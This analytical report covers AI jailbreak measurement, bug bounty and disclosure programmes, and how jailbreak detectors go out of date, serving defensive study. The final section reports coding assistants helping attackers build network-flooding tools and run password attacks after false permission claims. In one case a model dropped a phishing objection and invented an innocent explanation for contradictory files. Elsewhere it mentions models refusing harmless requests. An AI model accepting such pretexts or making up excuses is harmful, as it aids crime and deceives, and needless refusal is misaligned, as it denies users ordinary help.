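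The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. MLCommons calls the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap. Comparing results with and without an attack shows how many of the unsafe answers the jailbreak adds, which an attack success rate alone does not. A model that answers 18% of attacked requests may have weak defences against jailbreaks, or it may answer nearly as many when asked directly, in which case the jailbreak is not the main problem.

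The gap differed sharply between small and large models, so the 7.57-point average represents neither group well. The three smaller models, with 31 billion parameters or fewer, had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight models count equally, the five larger ones had a mean gap slightly below zero. Maple and colleagues treat the effect of size as tentative because only three of the models were small.

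Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. They may have responded more cautiously when they detected an attack, or they may have failed to interpret the disguised request. Grading errors could also explain the result. MLCommons found that its judge models tended to label safe answers as unsafe, the opposite of FAR.AI's problem. If the judges made this error less often on attacked prompts, the tested models would seem to improve under attack.

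These models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for, as ChatGPT did in 2023 when it refused to add 1 and 1. An operator can check for this by putting harmless requests inside the same attacks. If the model refuses those too, its good score is little evidence of how it will handle new jailbreaks.

MLCommons keeps its attacks secret, partly so that developers can't train on them. It also withholds each model's results by category, because its judges make too many errors to give those results a reliable margin of error, so an operator can't look up how a particular model handles, for example, self-harm requests under attack. The published figures also don't apply to most commercial chatbots. The benchmark tested open-weight models, which Davies describes as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and its authors expect a system with added filters to do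 better than the model alone.

Neither benchmark measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and that omission favours strict safeguards. When FAR.AI sent its 360 requests to Fable 5 without any jailbreak in July, the service blocked every one before the model could answer. Anthropic had not yet loosened the biology classifier, so Fable 5's perfect score in biology came with an inconvenience to ordinary users that the leaderboard doesn't record. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses, including some under common attacks, with the share of related harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. The index so far covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out areas where the right answer depends on context.

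## Reports from outside: bug bounties and disclosure between exercises

Benchmarks and scheduled exercises cover only the attacks the testers chose to try. People outside the company try other attacks all year. For example, the Amazon report on Claude Fable 5 came within days of the model's release, after participants in Anthropic's bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak.

A crowd is more likely than a small team to include someone with an unusual idea. Suppose one tester in 500 would think of a certain technique. A red team of five has about a 1% chance of including one of them, while a crowd of 2,000 has a 98% chance. Outside reports can also arrive at any time. If an operator runs an exercise every six months, the average gap between a jailbreak becoming usable on a random day and the start of the next exercise is three months.

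Some outsiders collect jailbreaks independently of the developers. 0DIN, a bounty programme that covers many companies' models, said in its June 2026 post *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it already had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 when one made the news. 0DIN benefits from high counts, and a count without severity scores is a poor measure of risk. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading companies' models.

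### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

OpenAI's biology bounty began as a short contest, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026), which took applications from April 23 to June 22. It offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five of its biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The contest covered one model in the desktop version of the coding tool Codex. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) announced in *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* that the programme would become ongoing, with rolling applications and a $50,000 reward.

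Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also ran year-round as of May 2026. Accepted participants get the test questions and free access to the company's most advanced model with its current classifiers. One stated aim is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects vulnerabilities. The results of such tests would help an outsider estimate d in the residual-risk formula, but the programme page has none. Neither company's page gives the number of reports, awards or fixes, and OpenAI did not say in July whether anyone had won the $25,000.

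Anthropic has two other routes for reports. In January 2026, its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form for universal biology jailbreaks. Since early July, the company has also taken reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit there without a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), and finders may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

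| Route (date of the terms) | Subject | Who can use it | Top reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty (July 2026) | Biology, currently GPT-5.6 | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic's biology bounty (May 2026) | Biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | NDA, even for fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's public form (January 2026) | Biology, universal jailbreaks only | Anyone | None stated | None stated |
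| Anthropic's cyber channel (July 2026) | Hacking, Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |

OpenAI's public bounty covers other safety problems but excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*). The company may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects that outsiders can't learn which reports OpenAI accepts or why.

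Google, SpaceXAI and Meta offer less. Google pays up to $20,000 for attacks such as those that change a victim's account, but SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks don't qualify. Users can only flag them through each product's feedback tools. That rule seems not to have changed since August 2026. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, takes jailbreak reports at an email address that it listed separately from its bounty when it was called xAI. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* described Meta's bounties as limited to privacy and security issues. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August 2026 that SpaceXAI and Meta still excluded jailbreaks from their bounties.

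### Secrecy, self-grading and silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these arrangements keep many jailbreaks from being fixed. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as a researcher and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

The article recommends year-round programmes instead of windows of a month or two. OpenAI and Anthropic already had these for biology when it appeared. The remaining gap is in the subjects covered, because a jailbreak that works only for chemical weapons may earn no reward from either company.

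Their objection to the NDAs is stronger. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may not disclose any jailbreak without consent, "even resolved ones". It is also unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic asks finders in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to report separately to each affected company.

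Secrecy before a fix is easy to justify, because publishing a working jailbreak raises both the number of attempts and their success rate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. Publishing the prompt can still help attackers after a fix, because changing a few words can revive a blocked prompt, as with the old ChatGPT jailbreaks. This justifies withholding the prompt, but not hiding that the jailbreak existed or how long the fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to inform governments and other affected developers, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

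Nobody knows how many skilled people the NDAs keep away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite mostly critical comments on the forum Hacker News, including one from a person with relevant interests who called an NDA "a lot to ask". Low pay may also keep people away. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary guardrail jailbreak, and Anthropic pays nothing for cyber jailbreaks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes much larger rewards in OpenAI's general bug bounty. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it on the black market.

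Developers also grade the reports themselves, usually against rubrics that outsiders can't see. A company that advertises its safeguards has an incentive to grade a jailbreak as minor. When a hacker posted apparent jailbreaks of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information, SecurityWeek reports. Anthropic may well have been right, and developers need to check such claims, but an independent expert could have made the same finding more convincing. For this reason, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a published rubric and an appeals process.

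Some reports get no substantive answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, since a record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this explains xAI's silence, and an understaffed safety team would produce the same result.

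iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a similar complaint from a researcher, who says that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still works and that the company doesn't answer emails about its mistakes. The researcher had described several such techniques in July with colleagues from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. If the researcher is right, even people who work with an established security group may not get a reply.

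### Google's case against jailbreak bounties

Google has given the fullest argument for leaving jailbreaks out of bug bounties. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) point out that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. A bounty also pays the first person to report a flaw, so someone has to decide when two jailbreaks are the same, which is hard. There may be infinitely many jailbreaks, so it may be infeasible to mitigate them all. Instead of offering bounties, Google planned to fund selected researchers to study jailbreaks.

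Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, add that the feedback tools record details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need for long-term training across the whole model. But when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could flag a single answer but not explain a technique, and they received no acknowledgement.

They also dispute that fixes must take a long time, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Events in 2026 support both sides. Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique in under three weeks, but testers still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI's repeated fixes. Google is probably right that reports will never run out, but that isn't a good reason to refuse a report of a jailbreak that works today, just as software companies accept bug reports without expecting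 to find their last bug.

Google is less strict about secrecy than its rivals. It asks for reasonable notice before publication, but Brown and Jaycox write that "we buy bugs, not silence".

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, at the Software Engineering Institute, has taken in reports of software flaws that affect many companies, worked with those companies on fixes and arranged when the details become public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would vet the people who submit reports, grade each jailbreak on a common scale with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. A limited embargo would give developers time to fix the problem. Afterwards the finder could publish and collect a bounty funded by the developers, and the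 clearing house would release figures on severity and time to fix for each model.

This would help most with jailbreaks that work on several models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, so a finder who wants to warn everyone has to enter much the same information many times. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an arrangement to share information, but the public doesn't know how much they use it.

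FLARE-AI, a free tool that Longpre and colleagues released on July 1, 2026, is meant to replace the repeated forms with one. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool directs reports involving such material to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. For everything else, the finder fills in six required fields and up to 24 optional ones. The tool then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format and suggests who should receive it. The finder can send it to them or just download it, and FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

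One possible recipient of a report is the CERT Coordination Center. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts review the report with the institute's AI incident team. If the flaw warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected companies and can publish an identification number and a public notice.

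*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) acknowledges that FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at launch and could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up fixes. It also can't make a developer act. A full clearing house would be a valuable target for thieves because it would hold a collection of unfixed jailbreaks, a problem FLARE-AI mostly avoids. An embargo that ends with a fix doesn't suit open-weight models, which the developer can't repair after release.

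### What an operator can measure

An operator can learn from outside reports without waiting for a clearing house. It can record how many arrive, what share it confirms, how long fixes take and how often a flaw returns after a fix.

The number of reports means little alone. It may rise because the reward has doubled, or fall because researchers can't find the reporting form. Longpre and colleagues met many AI researchers who didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. An operator can test its own channel by asking an outsider to submit a known jailbreak and timing the response.

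The share of reports that are confirmed shows how much of the reporting is useful. Google's product teams made changes after about one in six of the first 140 or so reports on its generative AI products, roughly the same rate as in its other bounties. A low share may mean that reviewers are spending their time on invalid reports. In October 2026, Google stopped taking some reports in a separate open-source bounty because invalid AI-written ones had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

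A low share may also mean that reviewers give up too soon. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a technique that the security firm Mindgard demonstrated on video. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it, but Mindgard said it can work after repeated attempts. If a jailbreak succeeds once in 100 tries, a reviewer who makes ten tries has less than a 10% chance of seeing it work, and needs about 300 for a 95% chance. Operators should therefore record how many times they tried a jailbreak before rejecting the report. They should also ask whether the jailbreak is already public, and ask for the exact model version and how the finder reached it, which many forms leave out.

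The operator controls time to fix more directly than any other part of the exposure window. It should be measured from when the report arrives, because measuring from confirmation hides slow reviewing. The operator should also record separately when the jailbreak stopped being usable. For Fable 5, this was more than two weeks before the fix, because the model was withdrawn before the new classifier was ready. Anthropic spent about two weeks of that time reviewing the Amazon report with the government and other partners.

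The average time to fix can mislead if it leaves out reports that are still open. Suppose an operator receives ten valid reports, fixes eight in five days each and still has two open after 90 days. Its average would be five days. It is more honest to report that 80% were fixed within 30 days and that the oldest open case is 90 days old.

Thirty days is a reasonable benchmark for fixing serious jailbreaks, though some will need a much faster response. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before the company discloses serious flaws in other organisations' software from 90 days to 30. Neither Anthropic's biology bounty nor OpenAI's has a published deadline for fixing a jailbreak.

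If new reports keep using a technique that the operator thought it had blocked, the fix probably covered only the original wording. The overlap between outside reports and the red team's findings also gives a rough estimate of how many jailbreak techniques remain unknown. Suppose a red team finds 15 techniques, outsiders report 20, and 3 are on both lists. If all techniques were equally easy to find and the two groups worked independently, there would be about 15 × 20 / 3 = 100 in total, of which 68 would still be unknown. In practice, both groups tend to find the easy ones first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

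The calculation requires a rule for when two jailbreaks count as the same, the problem Brown and Jaycox raised. An operator could count them as one if a fix for either also stops the other.

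## Ten months of chatbot traffic: how jailbreak detectors go out of date

As attackers move on from blocked jailbreaks, a classifier's training examples become less like the prompts people are sending. Machine-learning researchers call this change drift. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy a jailbreak detector lost over ten months of 2023, and tested two ways of keeping a detector up to date without paying people to label new data.

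### Where the conversations came from

Companies keep their chatbot traffic private, so Piet and colleagues combined prompts from three public sources covering February to December 2023. The prompts have real dates, but they aren't the log of any one chatbot.

The 19,650 harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with a public chatbot. The researchers checked them for jailbreaks by running every prompt through Mistral 7B, a small open model, and reading the 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation tool flagged as toxic. They found 54 jailbreaks.

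About 3,000 of the attacks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered 76 reusable jailbreaks and a record of their votes from archived copies of the site. For each day, they drew ten at random. About half the draws were weighted towards jailbreaks with the most votes, which a newcomer would probably find first, and the rest towards those gaining votes fastest, which an enthusiast might be following.

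About 900 more jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were unreliable, since only about a third of the 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks were reusable. Many of the others were role-play stories written for a single purpose. The researchers sorted the prompts using keyword searches and manual checks. They then gave almost every jailbreak in the dataset its own harmful request, so that a detector couldn't do well by memorising the requests.

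The dates when jailbreaks became popular are therefore fairly realistic, but the daily mix is simulated from votes. About one prompt in six is an attack, a far higher share than a general-purpose chatbot is likely to receive. The study covers only reusable, human-written jailbreaks that work in a single message, and it assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

### How fast the detector fell behind

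The researchers trained a detector, a version of the small open model Llama 3.2, on the first month of labelled prompts and left it unchanged for the other nine. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. At first it missed 0.2% of attacks, and by the last month it missed 5.5%. An operator that receives 100 attacks a day would go from one miss every five days to five or six a day.

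The last month contained only a few hundred attacks, so 5.5% is about 20 missed prompts, possibly from only a handful of jailbreaks. The decline was gradual, though, with the detector's confidence falling over several months.

A larger study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), drew on 2.2 million conversations and found less change, with users' attacks becoming neither more toxic nor more complex over time. But it counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak whenever software rated both the user's text and the answer as toxic, which includes many conversations that involve no jailbreak. A new jailbreak can also be as long and as readable as an old one and still get past a detector that wasn't trained on its wording.

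### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Hiring people to label every prompt would keep a detector up to date, but at a prohibitive cost. Piet and colleagues used human labels only for the first month and then repeated a weekly cycle:

1. The current detector labels the week's new prompts as attacks or harmless.
2. The researchers add those prompts to the training data as if every label were correct.
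3. They train a new detector on everything collected so far, and it labels the following week.

| Detector | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | Attacks caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-labelling did as well as human labelling, and in the last month of data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining. Self-labelling works when each new jailbreak is similar enough to earlier ones for the current detector to detect it. The next version then trains on that jailbreak and can detect jailbreaks that differ slightly more from the earlier ones.

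The dataset favours this method because the 76 JailbreakChat jailbreaks appear about 40 times on average, so the detector has many chances to label each one correctly. A jailbreak that one attacker keeps private would give it far fewer chances.

### Testing whether a template works

Detecting a jailbreak unlike anything in the training data requires a different approach. Piet and colleagues' second method, active monitoring, tests what a prompt does to a model, regardless of what the prompt looks like, and needs no training on labelled jailbreaks.

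The monitor first checks whether the chatbot's answer was harmful, and drops the conversation if it was not. This saves computation because most conversations stop there. Next, a language model splits the user's prompt into a reusable template and the harmful request inside it, and gets this right about 95% of the time. The monitor then puts ten other requests into the template, each for a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral 7B. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

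Using ten types of harm helps avoid mistaking a long prompt written for one purpose for a jailbreak template. Such a prompt may get the same harmful answer whatever request the monitor inserts, so its answers show only one type of harm and it scores one out of ten. A real template scores much higher because the model answers each new request.

The monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts, with 1% false positives. The attempts it missed included some that had failed to produce a harmful answer, some with requests too mild to trigger the first check, and some that used weak or single-purpose jailbreaks. Its false positives included plainly harmful requests that Mistral answered without a jailbreak, and innocent prompts containing words such as "wound".

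The retrained detector was clearly better than the monitor on familiar jailbreaks, but worse on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset. Among the attempts that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% of the AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG ones, while the detector caught 10% and 14%. Most of the monitor's misses came from the splitting step, which handled partly nonsensical text poorly.

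Splitting would also fail against an attacker who breaks a task into innocent-looking pieces, as Trajectory Labs' testers did with Claude Fable 5.1, because there is no template to extract. A jailbreak that depends on abilities only a stronger model has might not work on Mistral, and the monitor would then wrongly clear it.

### A million conversations and a hundred attacks

Even a false positive rate of 0.1% can produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, 100 of them attacks, and its detector catches 96% of attacks, roughly the rate of the detector that was never retrained. It would flag 96 attacks and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so only about 9% of its alerts would be real attacks.

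In general, if a share π of conversations are attacks, and the detector flags a share t of the attacks and a share f of the harmless conversations, then

share of alerts that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In Piet and colleagues' dataset, where π is about one in six, 99.5% of the same detector's alerts would be real. The difference comes entirely from how common attacks are. Where attacks are rare, retraining to raise t from 96% to 99.7% adds only four real alerts a day and leaves the thousand false ones, so reducing f helps much more.

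A second check on the flagged conversations can do that. The next table compares two cases, both assuming that the check confirms 95% of the real attacks. In the first, it wrongly confirms 5% of the false alerts. In the second, it wrongly confirms half of the false alerts because it shares many of the first detector's mistakes.

| Per day (invented figures) | Detector alone | With a check that rarely repeats its mistakes | With a check that often repeats them |
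|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks flagged | 96 | 91 | 91 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 65% | 15% |

If an analyst needs five minutes per alert, the detector alone creates about 91 hours of work a day, and the better check reduces this to 12. However, the check dismisses five attacks that the detector caught, and it can't catch the four that the detector missed.

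A good second check should therefore use different evidence from the first. Active monitoring is a reasonable candidate because it is based on a prompt's effects rather than its wording, which the detector uses. If their errors were independent, the monitor would confirm 78 of the 96 real attacks and only 10 of the 1,000 false alerts, so 89% of the remaining alerts would be real. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a harmful request without a jailbreak could trigger a false alert from both. Repeated alerts from the same account are another source of evidence.

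Using the monitor on all traffic would be much less efficient, because its 1% false positive rate would produce 10,000 false alerts a day. When Piet and colleagues automatically added the monitor's detections to the detector's, the detection rate rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.1%. In the example, this means about 1,000 extra false alerts a day to catch one more familiar attack every ten days. The monitor is worth running for the unfamiliar attacks it finds, so its results should go to analysts rather than trigger blocks automatically.

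*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's production system, which checks traffic in two stages and flags 0.05% of it. At a million conversations a day, that would be 500 alerts. If 100 of the conversations were attacks and the system caught them all, a fifth of the alerts would be real.

### When the threshold doesn't fit the traffic

The calculation also assumes that the false positive rate measured in testing holds in use. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this assumption on detectors that read a model's internal signals. They set thresholds to flag 5% of a tidy collection of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 12% and 27% of the real prompts, depending on the model. If a 0.1% rate also grew fivefold, the example above would have 5,000 false alerts a day, and only 2% of all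 alerts would be real.

Setting the threshold on real prompts fixed the false positives, but the detectors still missed most attacks. At a 1% false positive rate, none of them caught more than 42% of attacks, averaged over 12 families of jailbreak. The usual summary score, AUROC, does not show this because it measures the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. For one family of attack on Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at its 5% threshold. It rated the attacks as more suspicious than most harmless prompts, but almost all of them scored below the most suspicious 5% of harmless prompts.

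These were older open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the attacks were all public, so an operator shouldn't treat the percentages as estimates for its own chatbot. It should ask detector vendors for the detection rate on each kind of attack, at a false positive rate it can tolerate on its own traffic.

### When self-labelling entrenches mistakes

A detector that trains on its own labels can reinforce its errors. If it labels a new jailbreak as harmless, the next version trains on that label and becomes more confident in the mistake.

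This seems to have happened when Piet and colleagues reduced the human labelling from a month to a week. At 1% false positives, a detector retrained weekly on its own labels caught 97.5% of attacks, compared with 98.0% for one that was never retrained. Retraining monthly lowered the figure to 96.7%, and retraining every two months lowered it to 96.3%. Detectors retrained on human labels stayed at 99.7% or above, so the decline came from the detectors' own labels rather than from retraining itself. At a stricter threshold of 0.3% false positives, however, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels caught 97.3% of attacks, compared with 95.5% without retraining.

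Attempts to save money also made self-labelling worse. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least certain about cut detection from 99.8% to 97.8%. The easy examples seem to limit the detector's mistakes.

Malware detection offers a longer record. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes DroidEvolver, a self-labelling detector for malicious Android apps that had performed well in its original tests. When later researchers tested it with a realistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps, its accuracy suddenly collapsed, which they called self-poisoning. An improved version also deteriorated quickly when it relied only on its own labels. The *ADAPT* method does better, partly because it sets separate confidence thresholds for harmless and malicious apps. Self-labelling can therefore work with enough care.

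If one prompt in six is an attack, then at the error rates used above, about one in 200 of the prompts that a detector labels as attacks is harmless. At the realistic ratio of 100 attacks in a million conversations, 91% of the prompts labelled as attacks are harmless. Retraining on those labels would mostly teach the detector to flag harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues' strong results therefore don't establish that unchecked self-labelling would work on a real chatbot's traffic.

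Having people confirm the alerts before retraining would remove most of the wrong attack labels, and a second check would make this practical. Finding the attacks wrongly labelled as harmless is harder. The example has four a day among almost a million unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 4% chance of including any. Active monitoring is a better way to look for them. Of the attacks that the retrained detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful answer, and the monitor caught three-quarters of those.

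### Learning from one example

Once someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer can respond before the next scheduled retraining. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how much protection a developer can get from a few examples. They gave the defence as few as one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote about 1,000 variations on each strategy, keeping the style and changing the harmful request. The researchers then retrained an input classifier on the variations and on harmless prompts, keeping its refusal rate the same.

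With one example per strategy, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for modified versions, such as the same attack in a different code. The average success rate after retraining was about 1.3% when the training included variations of the examples, compared with 12% when it didn't.

The modified versions were still variants of attacks the classifier had seen, so the test gives no evidence of protection against a seventh strategy. The method also can't start until the developer has an example of the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful answer could do great damage. Rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges, where a fix can arrive before most of the harm. In the residual-risk formula,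 it shortens the time p stays high after a jailbreak is discovered but does little to prevent the first successful attacks.

In May 2025, Anthropic listed rapid response in its safeguards plan for models under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against weapons misuse.

Later studies have exposed two weaknesses. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that attackers can corrupt the new training data, so that the retrained classifier blocks harmless requests or lets some jailbreaks through. Updating a detector to catch one attack can also weaken its protection against others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's stored examples of harmful prompts with examples of the family it had been missing. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 fell from 79% to 73%. On another model, Mistral, the change cut detection of the target family from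 44% to 32% and of the others from 47% to about 10%. A developer that tests only the jailbreak it has just fixed would miss the drop in detection of the other families.

### Keeping a detector current in 2026

The best recent evidence on live traffic comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a guardrail (a classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs). *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated this guardrail since April 2026. The system starts from at least 30 staff-confirmed examples of a new threat. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and the system keeps all those that the current guardrail misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones.

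An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Between April and June, 15 new threats needed an update and the system handled 14. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples. The evaluation team was mostly academics but included Sangfor employees, and the test data came mainly from Sangfor customers' traffic, so other operators may get different results.

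Sangfor's design has defences against these problems. Human confirmation makes the training data harder to poison. Each new version starts from the same base model, so engineers can discard a bad update completely. The system also releases an update only if the new version's score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points.

An outdated detector can also fail by blocking too much. On a test of role-play prompts, the guardrail that Sangfor deployed in March caught 97% of the harmful prompts but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. An operator that tracked only missed attacks would not have noticed this problem. The update reduced the share of harmless prompts blocked to 1.7% without lowering the detection rate.

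Sangfor finds some threats automatically by looking for conversations unlike anything in the training data, and passes them to staff once it has at least 30 similar ones. This should find a popular new jailbreak but not one that an attacker uses only ten times. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also retrains a guardrail when unfamiliar prompts appear. In Ming and colleagues' tests, it never reacted to two new kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked ordinary.

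Other researchers watch for drift in the detector's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares recent scores with an earlier sample and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. The alarm worked in 87% of tests, usually within about 40 prompts. But most of the tests replaced harmless prompts with a stream of mainly harmful ones, a much larger change than a new jailbreak would cause. If attacks make up 100 of a million conversations, they can shift the distribution of scores by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little to detect in a window of 100 or 200 prompts. Such an alarm is better suited to detecting the arrival of a new kind of user. Varied traffic also made false alarms 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the alarm.

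Detectors can also go out of date when the developer updates the model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) finds that small updates can silently break classifiers that rely on the model's internal representation of text, and advises retraining them after every update. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) examines similar classifiers for Google's models and concludes that changes in the input remain a difficult problem, both for these classifiers and for separate language models used as classifiers.

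Given Piet and colleagues' results, monthly retraining is a sensible starting point for handling gradual drift, but operators should retrain at once after a new jailbreak or a model update. They can sometimes avoid full retraining. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate how likely each of a classifier's decisions is to be wrong, correct the doubtful ones, and retrain the classifier only when those corrections fail. With either method, operators should then reset the threshold on recent traffic and test the classifier on old jailbreaks as well as new ones.

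## What real attackers typed, and the signals an operator can watch

Piet and colleagues' detectors learned from jailbreaks that people had posted for others to copy. Criminals have no reason to publish what works for them, so public collections may not be typical of their prompts. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, analyses prompts from attackers' own machines. Many of these attackers got the model's help by telling it that they had permission, without using anything that a jailbreak collection would include.

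### Prompts from attackers' machines

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Some attackers exposed these logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos, which collected such logs, calls its collection significant but doesn't give the total number of attackers or prompts. It describes about ten cases, some of them large. One has 64 sessions, and another has two sessions in which the model took more than 4,200 actions, mostly running commands.

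Talos found that users often got the tool's help just by claiming to own the equipment, or by describing the work as a bug bounty or a "capture the flag" hacking competition. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate jailbreak prompts. Some attackers split risky work over several sessions and files. Others wrote the claim of permission into the tool's saved memory, so it applied to every later session.

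One attacker asked for software to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test defences at home. After some questions about the target, the model wrote it. The model began to object when it became clear that many Android TVs were connecting to the system, but by then the attacker had the basic tool and seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. In another case, a model objected that a mass-mailing plan was close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up. The sender replied that the recipients were former users of the sender's site. The model dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted this claim.

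Refusals were inconsistent even for the same user. One attacker's model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorization, but in other sessions it carried out password attacks after the attacker said they owned the site or server. After a firm refusal, another attacker switched to an uncensored model, which complied. In at least one later attack, that second attacker's operation copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

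These cases can't provide a success rate, because Talos didn't count failed attempts. It also didn't compare model versions, and it saw only attackers careless enough to expose their logs. More careful attackers may use more elaborate methods. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if companies distrust the models' built-in safeguards. But the logs are direct evidence of what some criminals did, and a simple lie often got them past those safeguards.

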